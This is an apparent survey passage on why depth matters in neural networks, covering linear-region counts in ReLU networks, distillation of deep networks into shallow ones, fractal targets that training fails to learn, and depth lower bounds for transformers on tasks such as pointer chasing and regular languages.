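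These memorization tasks are a weaker test than they appear. In one experiment, the network started with almost as many regions as the 5,000 points it had to memorize. It had only about 2,200 parameters, which may explain its difficulty better than a shortage of regions does. Folding is also poorly suited to random labels, because folded regions cannot change independently. A target with a repeating pattern would better test whether training can discover folds.

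*Expressivity Saturation* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that making memorization harder can even reduce the number of regions. The study trained small networks on increasing numbers of randomly labelled points and counted every region in a bounded part of the input space. Networks trained on the largest sets had markedly fewer regions, and often a poor boundary between the two classes. Hanin and Rolnick's networks also failed on their hardest task. When training fails, a low count reflects the poor solution the optimizer found, so it can't be used to infer how many regions a good solution would have.

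### Starting from a network with many regions

A network that starts with many regions might keep them during training if random initialization is the only obstacle. Hanin and Rolnick did not train such a network, but they showed that the sawtooth is fragile under random noise. They also varied the size of the initial weights, because earlier work had suggested that larger weights would create more regions. This had little effect on the number of regions in the plane, before or after training.

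*Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization* (Milkert, Hyde and Laine, 2023) trains networks that start with many regions. Each layer computes a tent function whose peak can be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the first stage of training adjusts the positions of the peaks instead of the individual weights. Every choice of peaks gives $2^d$ linear pieces with $d$ layers, so this stage cannot reduce their number. One extra unit per layer adds up the tents with shrinking weights, which generalizes Yarotsky's approximation of the parabola. A final stage trains all the weights individually.

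On convex functions of one variable, this method gave errors orders of magnitude lower than standard initialization. The networks had five layers of four units and started with 32 pieces, not many more than the 21 that a single layer of 20 units can make. For a parabola, going from 21 to 32 well-placed pieces reduces squared error only about fivefold. The conventionally trained networks must therefore have used their units poorly, and most of the improvement probably came from placing the pieces better. The experiment does show that networks with many regions can be trained when their parameters are set up to protect those regions.

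The typical number of regions depends on more than the number of units. *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections* (Joyce and Verschelde, 2025) compared plain networks with networks in which some connections bypass layers, all with five hidden layers of four units. On average over four target functions, the networks with skip connections had more regions before and throughout training, even though both kinds have the same upper bound.

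### How many regions can anyone count?

All these counts come from small networks or from lines and planes through the input space. Hanin and Rolnick's method keeps a list of regions and checks, one unit at a time, which of them the unit splits, so it is fast only when the list stays short. Even at the typical rate of $N^n/n!$, a network with 192 units would have more than $10^{16}$ regions in a ten-dimensional slice of its input space.

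A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. Stargalla and colleagues proved that counting regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer, under all six of their definitions of a region, so a fast algorithm for it could also count the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. With two hidden layers, even deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard under the four definitions that depend only on the function the network computes.

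Their proof for deeper networks starts from a logical formula with $n$ true-or-false variables. They build a network that outputs zero everywhere except in small bumps around the corners of a cube that correspond to solutions of the formula. With three hidden layers, they can make each solution add exactly $2^n$ regions, if regions are defined as open and connected. A formula with no solutions then gives one region, and a formula with $k$ solutions gives $1+k\,2^n$. Any algorithm that estimates the count to within a factor smaller than $2^n+1$ could therefore tell whether the formula has a solution, which is NP-hard. The result on estimation covers the four function-based definitions but not activation patterns.

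These are worst-case results. For a single layer with generic weights, Zaslavsky's formula gives the number of regions, and the hard cases are networks whose folds meet in special ways. Counting regions may be easier for trained networks than in the worst case, and Stargalla and colleagues suggest looking for algorithms that exploit their lower counts. But nobody has a general method for checking how close a large network comes to the maximum number of regions.

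### Regions near the data

Measuring the density of folds near typical inputs avoids the need to list regions. Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, add a little random noise to a trained network's thresholds and calculate the average amount of region boundary close to each input. They call the average over the data the local complexity, and show that it is approximately

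$$\mathrm{LC}\approx\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla z_i(x)\|\,\rho_i(z_i(x))\big],$$

where the sum at each input includes only the units that can affect the output there. This is the same product of slope and threshold density as in the calculation for random networks. Here the weights are the trained ones and the inputs come from the data, so sampling inputs and computing slopes is enough to estimate it.

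Local complexity is related to how many dimensions each layer uses. Patel and Montúfar define a layer's local rank as the average number of independent directions in which its values can change when the input changes slightly. If all slopes are bounded, a network whose layers have low local rank must have low local complexity. In one experiment, they trained a four-layer network with 200 units per layer to map one set of Gaussian random vectors to another, and both local rank and local complexity dropped suddenly late in training. On other data, the changes in rank were less simple.

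Local complexity is also linked to robustness, meaning resistance to small input changes chosen to alter the network's answer. Such changes are harder to find where the output has a small slope. Patel and Montúfar prove that low local complexity limits the average slope, provided the later layers do not amplify changes too much. When they trained a network of the same size on 1,000 MNIST images, local complexity and average slope both fell late in training, and robustness improved. Humayun and colleagues had reported a similar late drop in 2024.

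This evidence is partly correlational, and the bound also depends on amplification by the later layers, which changes during training. The evidence still counts against treating a large number of regions as a sign of a better network, because in these experiments the number of regions near the data fell while the networks became more robust. Patel and Montúfar also found that local complexity is usually lower with stronger weight decay, a training penalty that keeps weights small.

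### Do low counts mean that depth is unnecessary?

In their first paper, Hanin and Rolnick wrote that their results strongly suggest that "deeper networks do not learn more complex functions than shallow networks". In the second, they suggested more cautiously that depth may help mainly by making training easier. Their counts show that the networks they trained had far fewer regions than the maximum. They don't show that deeper networks learn no more complex functions, because two functions with the same number of regions can require shallow networks of very different sizes.

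The maximum of 1,024 numbers has only 1,024 linear regions, one for each number that can be the largest. A tournament of pairwise comparisons computes it with 3,069 units in ten hidden layers, while a network with two hidden layers needs a width of about 131,000 by Safran's bound. Although the function has few regions, computing it with few units depends on comparing the results of earlier comparisons.

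That example requires exact equality, but Eldan and Shamir's radial target shows the same thing for approximation. In the network with two hidden layers, the first layer can approximate the squared coordinates by joining points on a parabola with straight lines. The sum of these approximations is convex, so along any line it crosses a given level at most twice. Each second-layer unit therefore adds at most two breakpoints along the line, and each first-layer unit adds at most one. With $N$ units, the network has at most $2N+1$ pieces along any line, which is within about a factor of two of Hanin and Rolnick's typical count. Yet a network with only one hidden layer needs exponential width to approximate the same target.

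The second layer helps because its units in this network fold along surfaces that are nearly spheres, while a first-layer unit can fold only along a hyperplane. A one-layer network needs a huge number of flat folds to approximate a set of such spheres. Counting pieces along a line does not distinguish the two kinds of fold.

A high region count can also exaggerate how much a trained network's function bends. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) describes earlier findings that many regions in trained networks have nearly the same affine function as their neighbours. Comparing functions directly is a more informative way to find out whether a trained network needs its depth. Hanin and Rolnick cite one such comparison, in which Ba and Caruana (2014) found that shallow networks can often learn to imitate trained deep ones.

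## Can training find the functions that need depth?

Training can find some of the functions that need depth but fails to find others, even when a small deep network can compute them exactly. The usual training method, gradient descent, chooses each step using the gradient, the rates at which the error changes with each parameter. Where all these rates are close to zero, training makes almost no progress.

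### Shallow networks that imitate deep ones

Training can miss good weights even when a shallow network is large enough to have them. Ba and Caruana (2013) demonstrated this in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* using TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech for the task of identifying phonemes, the individual sounds of a language. They first trained shallow and deep networks on the correct labels. Then they built a teacher by averaging the outputs of nine convolutional networks, which apply the same small set of weights at many positions of the input. New shallow networks learned to reproduce the teacher's scores on the same 1.1 million examples, without using the labels.

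| Network | Trained on | Parameters | Phoneme errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer of 8,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 23.1% |
| One hidden layer of 400,000 units | Labels | 180 million | 23.6% |
| Three hidden layers of 2,000 units | Labels | 12 million | 21.9% |
| Convolutional layer, then three hidden layers | Labels | 13 million | 19.5% |
| Nine convolutional networks, averaged | Labels | 125 million | 18.5% |
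| One hidden layer of 8,000 units | Teacher's scores | 12 million | 21.6% |
| One hidden layer of 400,000 units | Teacher's scores | 180 million | 20.0% |

Making the shallow network 50 times wider did not help when it was trained on labels. A one-layer network with 8,000 units, trained on the teacher's scores instead, had an error rate of 21.6%, slightly better than the three-layer network of the same size. Weights that reach this error rate therefore existed for the shallow network, but training on the labels did not find them. The teacher's scores are probably easier to learn from because they rate all 183 possible answers instead of marking one as correct.

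Ba and Caruana concluded that a function learned by a deep network does not really have to be deep if a shallow network of the same size can imitate it. But the shallow network had an advantage in their comparison because it learned from a teacher, while the three-layer network did not. A deep network trained the same way might also have improved.

The result did not carry over well to images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object, the shallow student needed a convolutional layer and 30 times as many parameters as its teacher, and was still several percentage points less accurate. Urban, Geras and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment in *Do Deep Convolutional Nets Really Need to be Deep and Convolutional?*, using better teachers and giving student and teacher similar numbers of parameters. Their best single teacher had eight convolutional layers, two other hidden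 layers and 5.3 million parameters, and classified 92.8% of new images correctly. Averaging the outputs of 16 such networks raised this to 93.8%.

Networks with 10 million parameters trained on the labels reached 84.6% accuracy with one convolutional layer, 88.9% with two, 91.2% with three and 91.75% with four. Training the same designs to imitate a teacher made up of 16 networks improved accuracy in all four cases. But the students still needed several convolutional layers to come close to the teacher's accuracy, though fewer than the teacher had.

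A successful imitation proves that a small shallow network for the task exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that none exists, since training may again have failed to find it. Urban and colleagues reduced that doubt by using an automatic search to choose each student's layer widths, learning rate and other settings.

### A fractal that deep networks can express but not learn

Training can fail to find good weights for deep networks too. *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* (Malach and Shalev-Shwartz, 2019) showed this with targets based on fractals, the simplest of which is the Cantor set. To construct it, we remove the middle third of the interval from 0 to 1, then the middle third of each remaining piece, and so on. After $n$ steps, $2^n$ short intervals remain. The network must output $+1$ on these intervals and $-1$ in the gaps.

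A deep network can fold the two remaining pieces onto each other at every step, much as it does for Telgarsky's sawtooth. Each step takes two hidden layers of ten units each, so 20 steps take 400 units. A network with one hidden layer needs more than a million units, because each of the $2^{20}$ intervals needs its own linear piece.

How hard the target is to learn depends on where the examples are. Half of them are positive, and a share $p_j$ of the negative ones come from the gaps made at step $j$. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz define the approximation curve

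$$P(j)=\tfrac12+\tfrac12(p_1+\dots+p_j).$$

This is the accuracy of a network that gets the first $j$ steps right and ignores the finer gaps. A network that handles five of ten steps is 75% accurate if the negative examples are spread evenly over the steps, but even one that handles nine does no better than chance if they all come from the tenth.

In the second case, gradient descent fails. If a network has $k$ units per layer and $t$ layers, counting the output layer, and a step $m<n$ satisfies $(3/2)^m>4tk^2/\delta$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the random initial weights, no component of the gradient is larger than $5\,(P(m)-\tfrac12)$.

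After $m$ steps the remaining intervals have a total length of $(2/3)^m$, so probably no unit switches on or off inside any of them, which makes the network affine on each one. If all the gaps that contain negative examples are inside these intervals, each interval holds equal shares of positive and negative examples, placed symmetrically around its centre. The effects of a small weight change on the positive and negative examples then cancel, so the gradient is zero.

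A network with 76 hidden layers of ten units each can label a 38-step Cantor set without error. But if all the negative examples come from the last step, the gradient is exactly zero for at least 99% of random starting points, so training from those points never changes the weights.

The theorem covers only this one-dimensional set. It assumes a particular range for the initial weights, initial thresholds of ½, error measured by the hinge loss $\max(0,1-yf(x))$, and a gradient averaged over the whole distribution. A gradient computed from a finite sample is not exactly zero, and Malach and Shalev-Shwartz argue, without a full proof, that the resulting random steps are very unlikely to lead to a good network. The example is also extreme, because after 38 steps the intervals are about $7\times10^{-19}$ long, too short for standard 64-bit numbers to resolve over most of the interval from 0 to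 1.

The experiments used two-dimensional fractals with five steps, and ordinary training on 50,000 examples. The table gives the best accuracy reached at any width from 10 to 400 units per layer.

| Fractal | Smallest copies | One hidden layer, even spread | Five hidden layers, even spread | Five hidden layers, finest spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sierpinski triangle | 243 | 90% | 98% | 98% |
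| Cantor set | 1,024 | 74% | 99% | 78% |
| Pentaflake | 3,125 | 76% | 90% | 56% |
| Vicsek | 3,125 | 68% | 86% | 59% |

Depth clearly helped when the negative examples were evenly spread. On the Cantor set, a network with five hidden layers of 20 units matched the 87% accuracy of one with two hidden layers of 400 units, using about 1,800 parameters instead of 162,000. When more of the negative examples came from the smallest gaps, accuracy fell sharply on every fractal except the Sierpinski triangle, which has the fewest pieces.

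The drop on the Cantor set was a failure of training, because the network had enough capacity. Under the even spread, each step's gaps contain a tenth of the examples, so a network with 99% accuracy must label nearly all of the finest gaps correctly. The same weights would score above 90% under the finest spread. Training under the finest spread reached only 78%, even though more of the examples came from the gaps the network had to learn.

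### Why a shallow network must get partway

Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured more generally that if shallow networks do hardly better than chance on a target, gradient-based training of a deep network will fail on it. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, proved a version of this for inputs spread uniformly over a cube of fixed dimension. A shallow network weakly approximates a target if it beats always outputting zero by at least one over some polynomial. If no network with two hidden layers can weakly approximate the target, even at more than polynomial width, then a polynomial number of gradient descent steps on a deep network barely changes its error.

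The proof treats each parameter separately. The derivative of the network's output with respect to a parameter is a function of the input, and under standard initialization it varies slowly. A network with two hidden layers can approximate any such function. The corresponding component of the gradient measures how well this derivative correlates with the target. If the correlation were noticeable, a shallow network could use it to approximate the target better than the trivial answer does. By assumption no shallow network can, so every component of the gradient must be tiny.

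The theorem implies that gradient descent cannot learn the sign of Telgarsky's sawtooth, although a deep network can represent it. But the theorem requires smooth units instead of ReLUs, exact gradients, and a target whose steepness grows very fast. A similar theorem for training on one example at a time would need unproved assumptions from cryptography, because Abbe and Sandon showed in 2020 that such training can carry out any efficient learning algorithm. The theorem also doesn't apply to Eldan and Shamir's targets or Daniely's sine, because one hidden layer seems able to approximate them weakly.

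It is also not enough for learning that a shallow network can weakly approximate a function. A parity function is the product of an unknown subset of $n$ bits, each $+1$ or $-1$. One hidden layer can represent any parity exactly. But under uniformly random inputs, two different parities are uncorrelated, so a guess that is wrong about one bit correlates with the target no better than a guess that is wrong about all of them. Malach and colleagues show that no efficient method based on approximate averages over the data can learn the class of all parities, because each average rules out only a few subsets, and 50 bits have about $10^{15}$ subsets.

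### Targets that networks learn one layer at a time

A target that rewards depth in training must therefore be too complex for a shallow network to approximate well, yet still contain simple parts that reduce the error when a network learns them. Recent theory builds such targets from several stages. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, study functions of the form

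$$f(x)=g\Big(\frac1{\sqrt q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}a_i\,P(w_i\cdot x)\Big),\qquad q=d^{\,\varepsilon},\quad 0<\varepsilon<1.$$

The input $x$ consists of $d$ independent Gaussian numbers. The target first reduces them to $q$ weighted sums, using unknown perpendicular directions $w_i$. It applies a polynomial $P$ of degree $k$ to each sum, adds the results with random weights $a_i$, and applies $g$ to the total. In the main example, $g$ is a hyperbolic tangent, $P$ is cubic, and $\varepsilon=\tfrac12$, so an input of 10,000 numbers is reduced to 100 and then to one.

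Learning the directions takes about $d^{1.5}$ examples, or a million for $d=10{,}000$, ignoring constant factors. A network with one hidden layer can then fit a cubic polynomial in the 100 sums. To improve further, it has to fit terms of degree six in those sums, which takes about $d^3$ examples, or a trillion. A network with two hidden layers can learn to compute the single number inside $g$ in its second layer, which also takes about $d^{1.5}$ examples. Fitting $g$ then takes hardly any more, because its input is just that number. Kernel methods, which fix their features in advance and learn only how to combine them, need $d^2$ examples for the quadratic part and $d^3$ for the cubic part.

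The proof for two hidden layers covers a network trained one layer at a time. The first layer gets a small number of gradient steps, each using new examples and rescaling every unit's weights to length 1. The second layer then gets one large, adjusted step, and the output weights are fitted by regularized least squares. Learning the directions takes about $d^{1+\varepsilon}$ examples, and training the second layer takes about $d^{k\varepsilon}$. The proof sets all the $a_i$ to 1 and requires $g$ to have a linear part and $P$ a quadratic part, so that the first layer gets a signal from the labels.

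The sample sizes for one hidden layer come from an informal argument, not a proven lower bound, but the simulations are consistent with them. Networks with two hidden layers began to learn near $d^{1.5}$ examples and did better than the best result predicted for networks with one. Training all layers together by the standard method worked about as well as training them one after another. For more than two hidden layers, Dandi and colleagues prove only that a layer can learn its own stage once the layers below have learned theirs perfectly.

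*On the Role of Depth in Deep Learning* (2026), a University of Chicago dissertation, also compares networks of different depths by how much data they need. It describes a family of functions that shallow networks can approximate but that are provably hard to learn from finite data without enough depth. It also finds that deeper models favour functions with a hidden low-dimensional structure, the kind that Dandi and colleagues build into their targets.

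Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that training can work through any number of stages. Their data come from an artificial grammar. A label expands into $s$ symbols by one of $m$ rules, each symbol expands in the same way, and $L$ levels of expansion produce a sequence of $s^L$ symbols. The learner receives only the final sequence and the label.

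Groups of symbols that come from the same parent symbol predict the label with the same probabilities, so a layer trained to predict the label from one group gives them all nearly the same output. This in effect recovers the parent, and the next layer works with a sequence $s$ times shorter. Under mild conditions on the rules, a convolutional network with $L$ layers whose groups match the grammar's needs about $m^L$ examples. Cagnetta and colleagues, who introduced this grammar in 2024, conjectured from experiments that a shallow network needs about $m^{s^L}$, but nobody has proved this. With $m=4$ rules, $s=2$ symbols per expansion and $L=5$ levels, the deep network needs about 1,024 examples and the conjectured figure for the shallow one is about $1.8\times10^{19}$.

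Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, have proofs for both sides. For eight bits, each $+1$ or $-1$, one of their targets is

$$\frac1{\sqrt3}\Big[\tfrac12(x_1x_2+x_3x_4+x_5x_6+x_7x_8)+\tfrac1{\sqrt2}(x_1x_2x_3x_4+x_5x_6x_7x_8)+x_1x_2\cdots x_8\Big].$$

The learner has to find which bits go together. Its first layer tests every product of two bits and keeps the four that correlate with the labels. The next layer tests products of those four, and so on. For 1,024 bits, each layer has about 2.1 million candidates to test, compared with $2^{1024}$ possible products. If the target were only the last term, taken over an unknown subset of the bits, it would be a parity, and the first layer would find no products that correlate with the labels.

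A network with a fixed number of layers cannot match the whole target if its units are smooth and its weights are not too large. Ren, Wang and Lee show that such a network behaves almost like a polynomial of degree below $\sqrt d$. That polynomial misses the products of $\sqrt d$ or more bits, which contribute at least a third of the target's average square. A shallow network can still learn the products of two bits, so the target satisfies the condition that Malach and colleagues found necessary.

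Both the training guarantee and the lower bound are far from practice. The deep network has units that multiply, and training sets its weights one at a time. For 1,024 bits, the proof guarantees success only with more than $10^{34}$ examples per layer, ignoring constants, though far fewer may be enough. The lower bound doesn't cover ReLUs. For networks with two hidden layers whose weight matrices can at most double a vector's length, it applies only when the number of bits exceeds $2^{4096}$.

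### When the labels hide the steps

Some targets have useful intermediate steps that the final label does not reveal. For example, a deep circuit can compute a cryptographic function in simple steps, but the output is designed to hide them. In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (2026), Daniely avoids this problem by supplying labels for the steps. An image labeled "car" might also have labels for wheels, windows and curved lines. If each label is a simple function of the input or of simpler labels, a residual network trained one layer at a time can learn them all efficiently, without information about which labels depend on which.

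The hierarchy can have any depth. For any circuit of polynomial size, Daniely can construct a set of labels that lets the network learn to compute the circuit's output. If the network were trained only on the final labels, it probably could not learn some of these functions.

Depth helps learning most when a target has intermediate steps that a network can learn in order, with each step improving its predictions before it learns the later ones. Daniely suggests that the internet provides such steps for language models because people have described so many things there at every level of difficulty. That would help explain why deep networks learn so well from natural data, but it is a hypothesis about the data, which the theorem does not establish.

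## What do extra layers let a transformer compute?

Each layer lets a transformer's tokens exchange information once more, so a transformer with more layers can follow longer chains of dependent steps. On some tasks, adding one or two layers doubles the length of the chain it can follow.

A feedforward network reads all its inputs at once, so a single hidden layer can combine them if it is wide enough. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, however long the text is, and moves information between tokens only in self-attention, once per layer. A step that needs a result just computed at another token can't happen until the next layer. Wider vectors let more information move between tokens, but it still moves only once per layer. If a vector were long enough to hold the whole text, one layer could gather the text at a single token, and a wide enough MLP could compute the answer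 from it. Lower bounds on depth therefore have to assume a limit on the width or the precision of the numbers.

### Following a chain of pointers

Suppose that each token in a text points to an earlier token, and the task is to start at token 20 and follow eight pointers:

$$20\to17\to15\to12\to9\to8\to5\to3\to1.$$

Following one pointer per layer takes eight layers, but three are enough if all the tokens follow pointers in parallel. In the first layer, each token attends to the token it points to and copies that token's pointer. Token 20 then stores 15, which is two steps along the chain, while token 15 stores 9, token 9 stores 5 and token 5 stores 1. In the second layer, each token attends to the token two steps along and copies the pointer stored there, so token 20 stores 9 and token 9 stores 1. In the third layer, token 20 copies the 1 from token 9. The distance doubles at every layer,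 so following $k$ pointers takes about $\log_2 k$ layers, or ten for a thousand.

In $k$-hop lookup, the model has to work out the pointers from repetitions in the text. A hop goes from a token to the most recent earlier copy of it, then one place to the right. In the string b c a b a, the last a hops to the second b, which hops to c. Language models need a single hop to continue a phrase that has already appeared in the text, and the attention heads that perform it are called induction heads.

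Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) that $\lfloor\log_2 k\rfloor+2$ layers are enough for $k$ hops, with one attention head per layer and a width that does not grow with the length of the text. A thousand hops therefore take 11 layers, and a single hop takes two. For a single hop, each token copies the identity of the token before it in the first layer, then looks in the second layer for a position whose copy matches its own identity. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves, without relying on any conjecture, that doing even one hop in a single layer requires a transformer exponentially larger than the two-layer one.

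For many hops, Sanford and colleagues prove a matching conditional lower bound, that depth must grow in proportion to $\log k$ if the number of heads times the width stays well below $k$. The proof assumes a standard conjecture about parallel computing, that many machines with little memory each cannot quickly distinguish one long cycle from two cycles of half the length.

Doubling works because any token can attend directly to any earlier one. *Fast attention mechanisms* (2025) cites a result that recurrent networks, which carry a summary of the text forward one token at a time, need either depth proportional to $k$ or memory of order $N/k^6$ for a text of $N$ tokens. The same bound applies to some approximations of attention that use less compute.

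In 2025, Chen, Peng and Wu proved an unconditional lower bound for transformers with several layers. In their task, the transformer must apply a series of functions in turn, given a table of each function's values in the text. According to the summary in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang, 2025), a transformer with $k$ layers needs a width that grows as a power of the text length to compose $k+1$ functions, but with $k+1$ layers, a width that grows only as a power of the logarithm of that length is enough.

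A transformer can need one layer per function, far more than $\log_2 k$ layers, because the order of the text can prevent doubling. In most language models, a token can read only what comes before it, so it cannot look up anything in a later table. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) points out that the proof relies on this restriction and does not extend to transformers whose tokens can read in both directions.

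### Tracking a state and connecting a graph

The doubling method also applies to regular languages, the sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. Each symbol acts as a function that takes the machine's current state to its next one. To find the effect of a whole string, we can compose neighbouring functions in pairs, then compose the results in pairs, and so on. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer with

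$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$$

layers can recognize any given regular language on strings of length $n$.

They also proved that a transformer with $2\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+18$ layers can decide whether a path connects two given vertices in a graph with $n$ vertices. The transformer first records which pairs of vertices have an edge between them, then repeatedly joins shorter paths into longer ones. If there are paths of length at most $2^\ell$ from $i$ to $k$ and from $k$ to $j$, there is a path of length at most $2^{\ell+1}$ from $i$ to $j$. Each round of joining takes two layers, which handle all vertices at once.

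With 32 layers, the formulas guarantee success on strings of 64 symbols and graphs of 128 vertices. With 80 layers, the guarantee extends to 262,144 symbols and about 2.1 billion vertices. The last figure is unattainable in practice, because the construction needs a blank token for every triple of vertices. That is about two million tokens for 128 vertices and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion.

These constructions are proved without assumptions, but the claim that a fixed number of layers cannot do the same for inputs of every length depends on a conjecture about circuits. Threshold circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can simulate a fixed-depth transformer whose width grows at most polynomially with input length. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that such circuits cannot recognize every regular language or decide graph connectivity.

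Merrill and Sabharwal tested the depth formula on a task that resembles following five shuffled cups. Each symbol is one of 60 rearrangements of five objects, and after each symbol the network must give the combined rearrangement so far. They trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 symbols. For each size, they took the best of several training runs and recorded the last position $n$ at which accuracy was still at least 95%. For networks of width 512 with 6 to 24 layers, the results fit

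$$\text{depth}=4.8\,\log_2 n-15.8.$$

The fitted length rises from about 23 symbols at six layers to about 310 at 24. With depth fixed at six layers, raising the width from 128 to 1,024 increases the length only from about 9 to 30. If that trend continued, a six-layer network would need a width of about $2^{49}$ to reach 310 symbols, although the trend is based on only four widths.

The slope of 4.8 layers per doubling of length is close to the construction's 4, but the constants are far apart. With 24 layers, the construction guarantees success only up to 16 symbols. The theory therefore predicted how fast the required depth grows much better than it predicted the depth needed for a particular length.

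### A strict hierarchy from counting

Yang and colleagues proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that every additional layer increases what a certain kind of transformer can compute. These transformers round every number to a fixed precision, except for the sums inside attention. They can compute exactly what programs in C-RASP can, a small programming language whose basic operation is to count the earlier positions that have some property. Programs can nest one count inside another, and the nesting depth equals the transformer's number of layers.

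The theorem uses strings made of alternating blocks of $a$'s and $b$'s. Let $L_k$ be the set of such strings that begin with $a$ and have exactly $k$ blocks, so $aabbba$ is in $L_3$. To check that a string contains an $a$, then a later $b$, then another $a$ after that, a program first counts the $a$'s before each position. It then counts the $b$'s that have an $a$ before them, and then the $a$'s that have such a $b$ before them. Each count after the first depends on the previous one. A transformer with $k+1$ layers can recognize $L_{k+1}$, but one with $k$ layers cannot.

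The proof removes one layer of counting at a time. Every innermost comparison depends only on how many a's and b's have appeared so far. If we plot those two numbers as a point in the plane, the comparison is true on one side of a straight line and false on the other. A long enough string has room for a large rectangle that none of these lines crosses. Yang and colleagues fix the beginning and end of the string so that the middle part stays inside the rectangle, where the comparisons never change and can be replaced by constants. After repeating this until one layer of counting is left, they can swap a block of a's with a neighbouring block of b's without changing any total. The program gives the same answer for both strings, but one has $k+1$ blocks and the other has $k+3$, so the answer must be wrong for one of them.

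This theorem is compatible with the logarithmic depth of Merrill and Sabharwal, even though every $L_k$ is a regular language. Their formula gives 45 layers for any regular language on strings of 1,000 symbols, while the hierarchy requires 100 layers for $L_{100}$. The hierarchy applies to transformers that have no information about positions and must use one set of weights at every length. If a transformer could look up the symbol before each token, it could mark each place where the symbol changes and count the marks, which takes about two layers for any $k$. Yang and colleagues prove a similar hierarchy for transformers with common position encodings, using a different family of languages.

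They tested the prediction by training transformers without position encodings on strings of 201 to 250 symbols and testing them on strings of up to 400. At every position, the network had to determine which symbols could come next. This task is slightly easier than recognition, so the theory predicts that $k$ layers are enough for $L_{k+2}$. A string counted as correct only if the network was right at every position.

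| Language | Predicted depth | Accuracy at that depth | Accuracy with one layer fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L_4$ | 2 | 100% | 22% |
| $L_6$ | 4 | 100% | 37% |
| $L_8$ | 6 | 95% | 75% |
| $L_{10}$ | 8 | 96% | 77% |
| $L_{12}$ | 10 | 62% | 27% |

Training begins to succeed at close to the predicted depth. A network with one layer too few can still do fairly well, because the theorem only implies that it fails on some strings, which may be much longer than 400 symbols. The result for $L_{12}$ also shows that training can fail even with enough layers.

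### One layer against two

Several papers from 2026 quantify the limits of a single attention layer. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention layer with $k$ heads and no MLP cannot do $(k+1)$-hop lookup. Such a layer therefore needs at least 1,000 heads to follow 1,000 hops, whereas 11 layers with one head each are enough. The proof encodes $k+1$ bits as a string in which following the hops reveals their parity.

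Hsu (2026), in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity*, allows some processing after attention. If a ratio of two polynomials computes parity from the layer's output, the number of heads times the degree of those polynomials must grow in proportion to the number of bits.

Comparing pairs is another task that needs two rounds. Yu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *InfoFlow*, consider a list of $T$ vectors and ask for the smallest value of $2(1+x_s\cdot x_t)$ over all pairs. With two layers, each token can first find the partner that gives it the smallest value, and the second layer can then pick the smallest of these results. One head per layer and about $1/\varepsilon$ parameters are enough for an error of $\varepsilon$. A one-layer transformer with $H$ heads of dimension $m$ needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-q}$ parameters, where

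$$q=\frac{T-2H}{H(m+1)+1}-1.$$

For 100 vectors, one head of dimension 6 and an error of 0.1, the bound is more than $10^{11}$ parameters, ignoring constants. It is much weaker for wider layers. With eight heads of dimension 64, it gives no restriction until the list has more than 537 vectors.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, November 2026) proved a depth separation for depth-first search and showed that training can find the two-layer solution. Depth-first search follows edges to unvisited nodes and backs up at dead ends. The transformer reads a list of edges, each written as a source followed by a target, and writes down every node it visits. To make a move, it must find an edge that starts at the current node and copy its target.

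Before any attention, the target's vector does not indicate the source. In a two-layer transformer, the first layer can copy each source into its target's vector, and the second can then search for the right source. A single layer has to bring information about all the edges to the last token at once. In a graph of $N$ nodes with many edges, this requires the product of the number of heads, width and precision to be of order $N^2$, compared with $N\log N$ for two layers. For 1,000 nodes, the products are about 1,000,000 and 10,000, ignoring constants. Ma and Sojoudi stress that the second layer reduces the attention width required, and that they make no claim about total parameters or running time.

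More layers let the search look ahead. With $k\ge3$ layers, a transformer can check whether a branch leads to the target within $1+2^{k-3}$ steps, which is 2 for three layers and 129 for ten. This doesn't guarantee a shorter search, because the target may lie beyond that distance.

The result on training covers only two layers. Ma and Sojoudi analyse gradient descent with infinitely small steps on a carefully arranged set of search traces, and prove that the trained network can search graphs it has not seen. As in earlier results on deep targets, the training data supply the intermediate steps. All the proofs have versions in Lean.

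### Writing out the steps

A language model can continue a computation beyond its last layer by writing down an intermediate result. It writes one token per pass, and that token becomes input to the first layer on the next pass. Text written this way before the answer is called a chain of thought. In the pointer example, a model that can follow only one pointer per pass could write 17, then 15, then 12, and reach token 1 after eight passes.

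In theory, a few written steps cannot replace added layers. Merrill and Sabharwal show that if the number of written steps grows only as $\log n$, fixed-depth threshold circuits can still simulate the transformer and its written steps. A transformer whose number of layers grows as $\log n$ can recognize regular languages and solve graph connectivity, so adding layers is more efficient on those tasks if the circuit conjectures hold.

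A transformer of fixed depth that writes a polynomial number of tokens can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A transformer of logarithmic depth that answers without writing these tokens cannot solve some of those problems, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Writing the tokens is slow, however, because the model has to produce them one after another.

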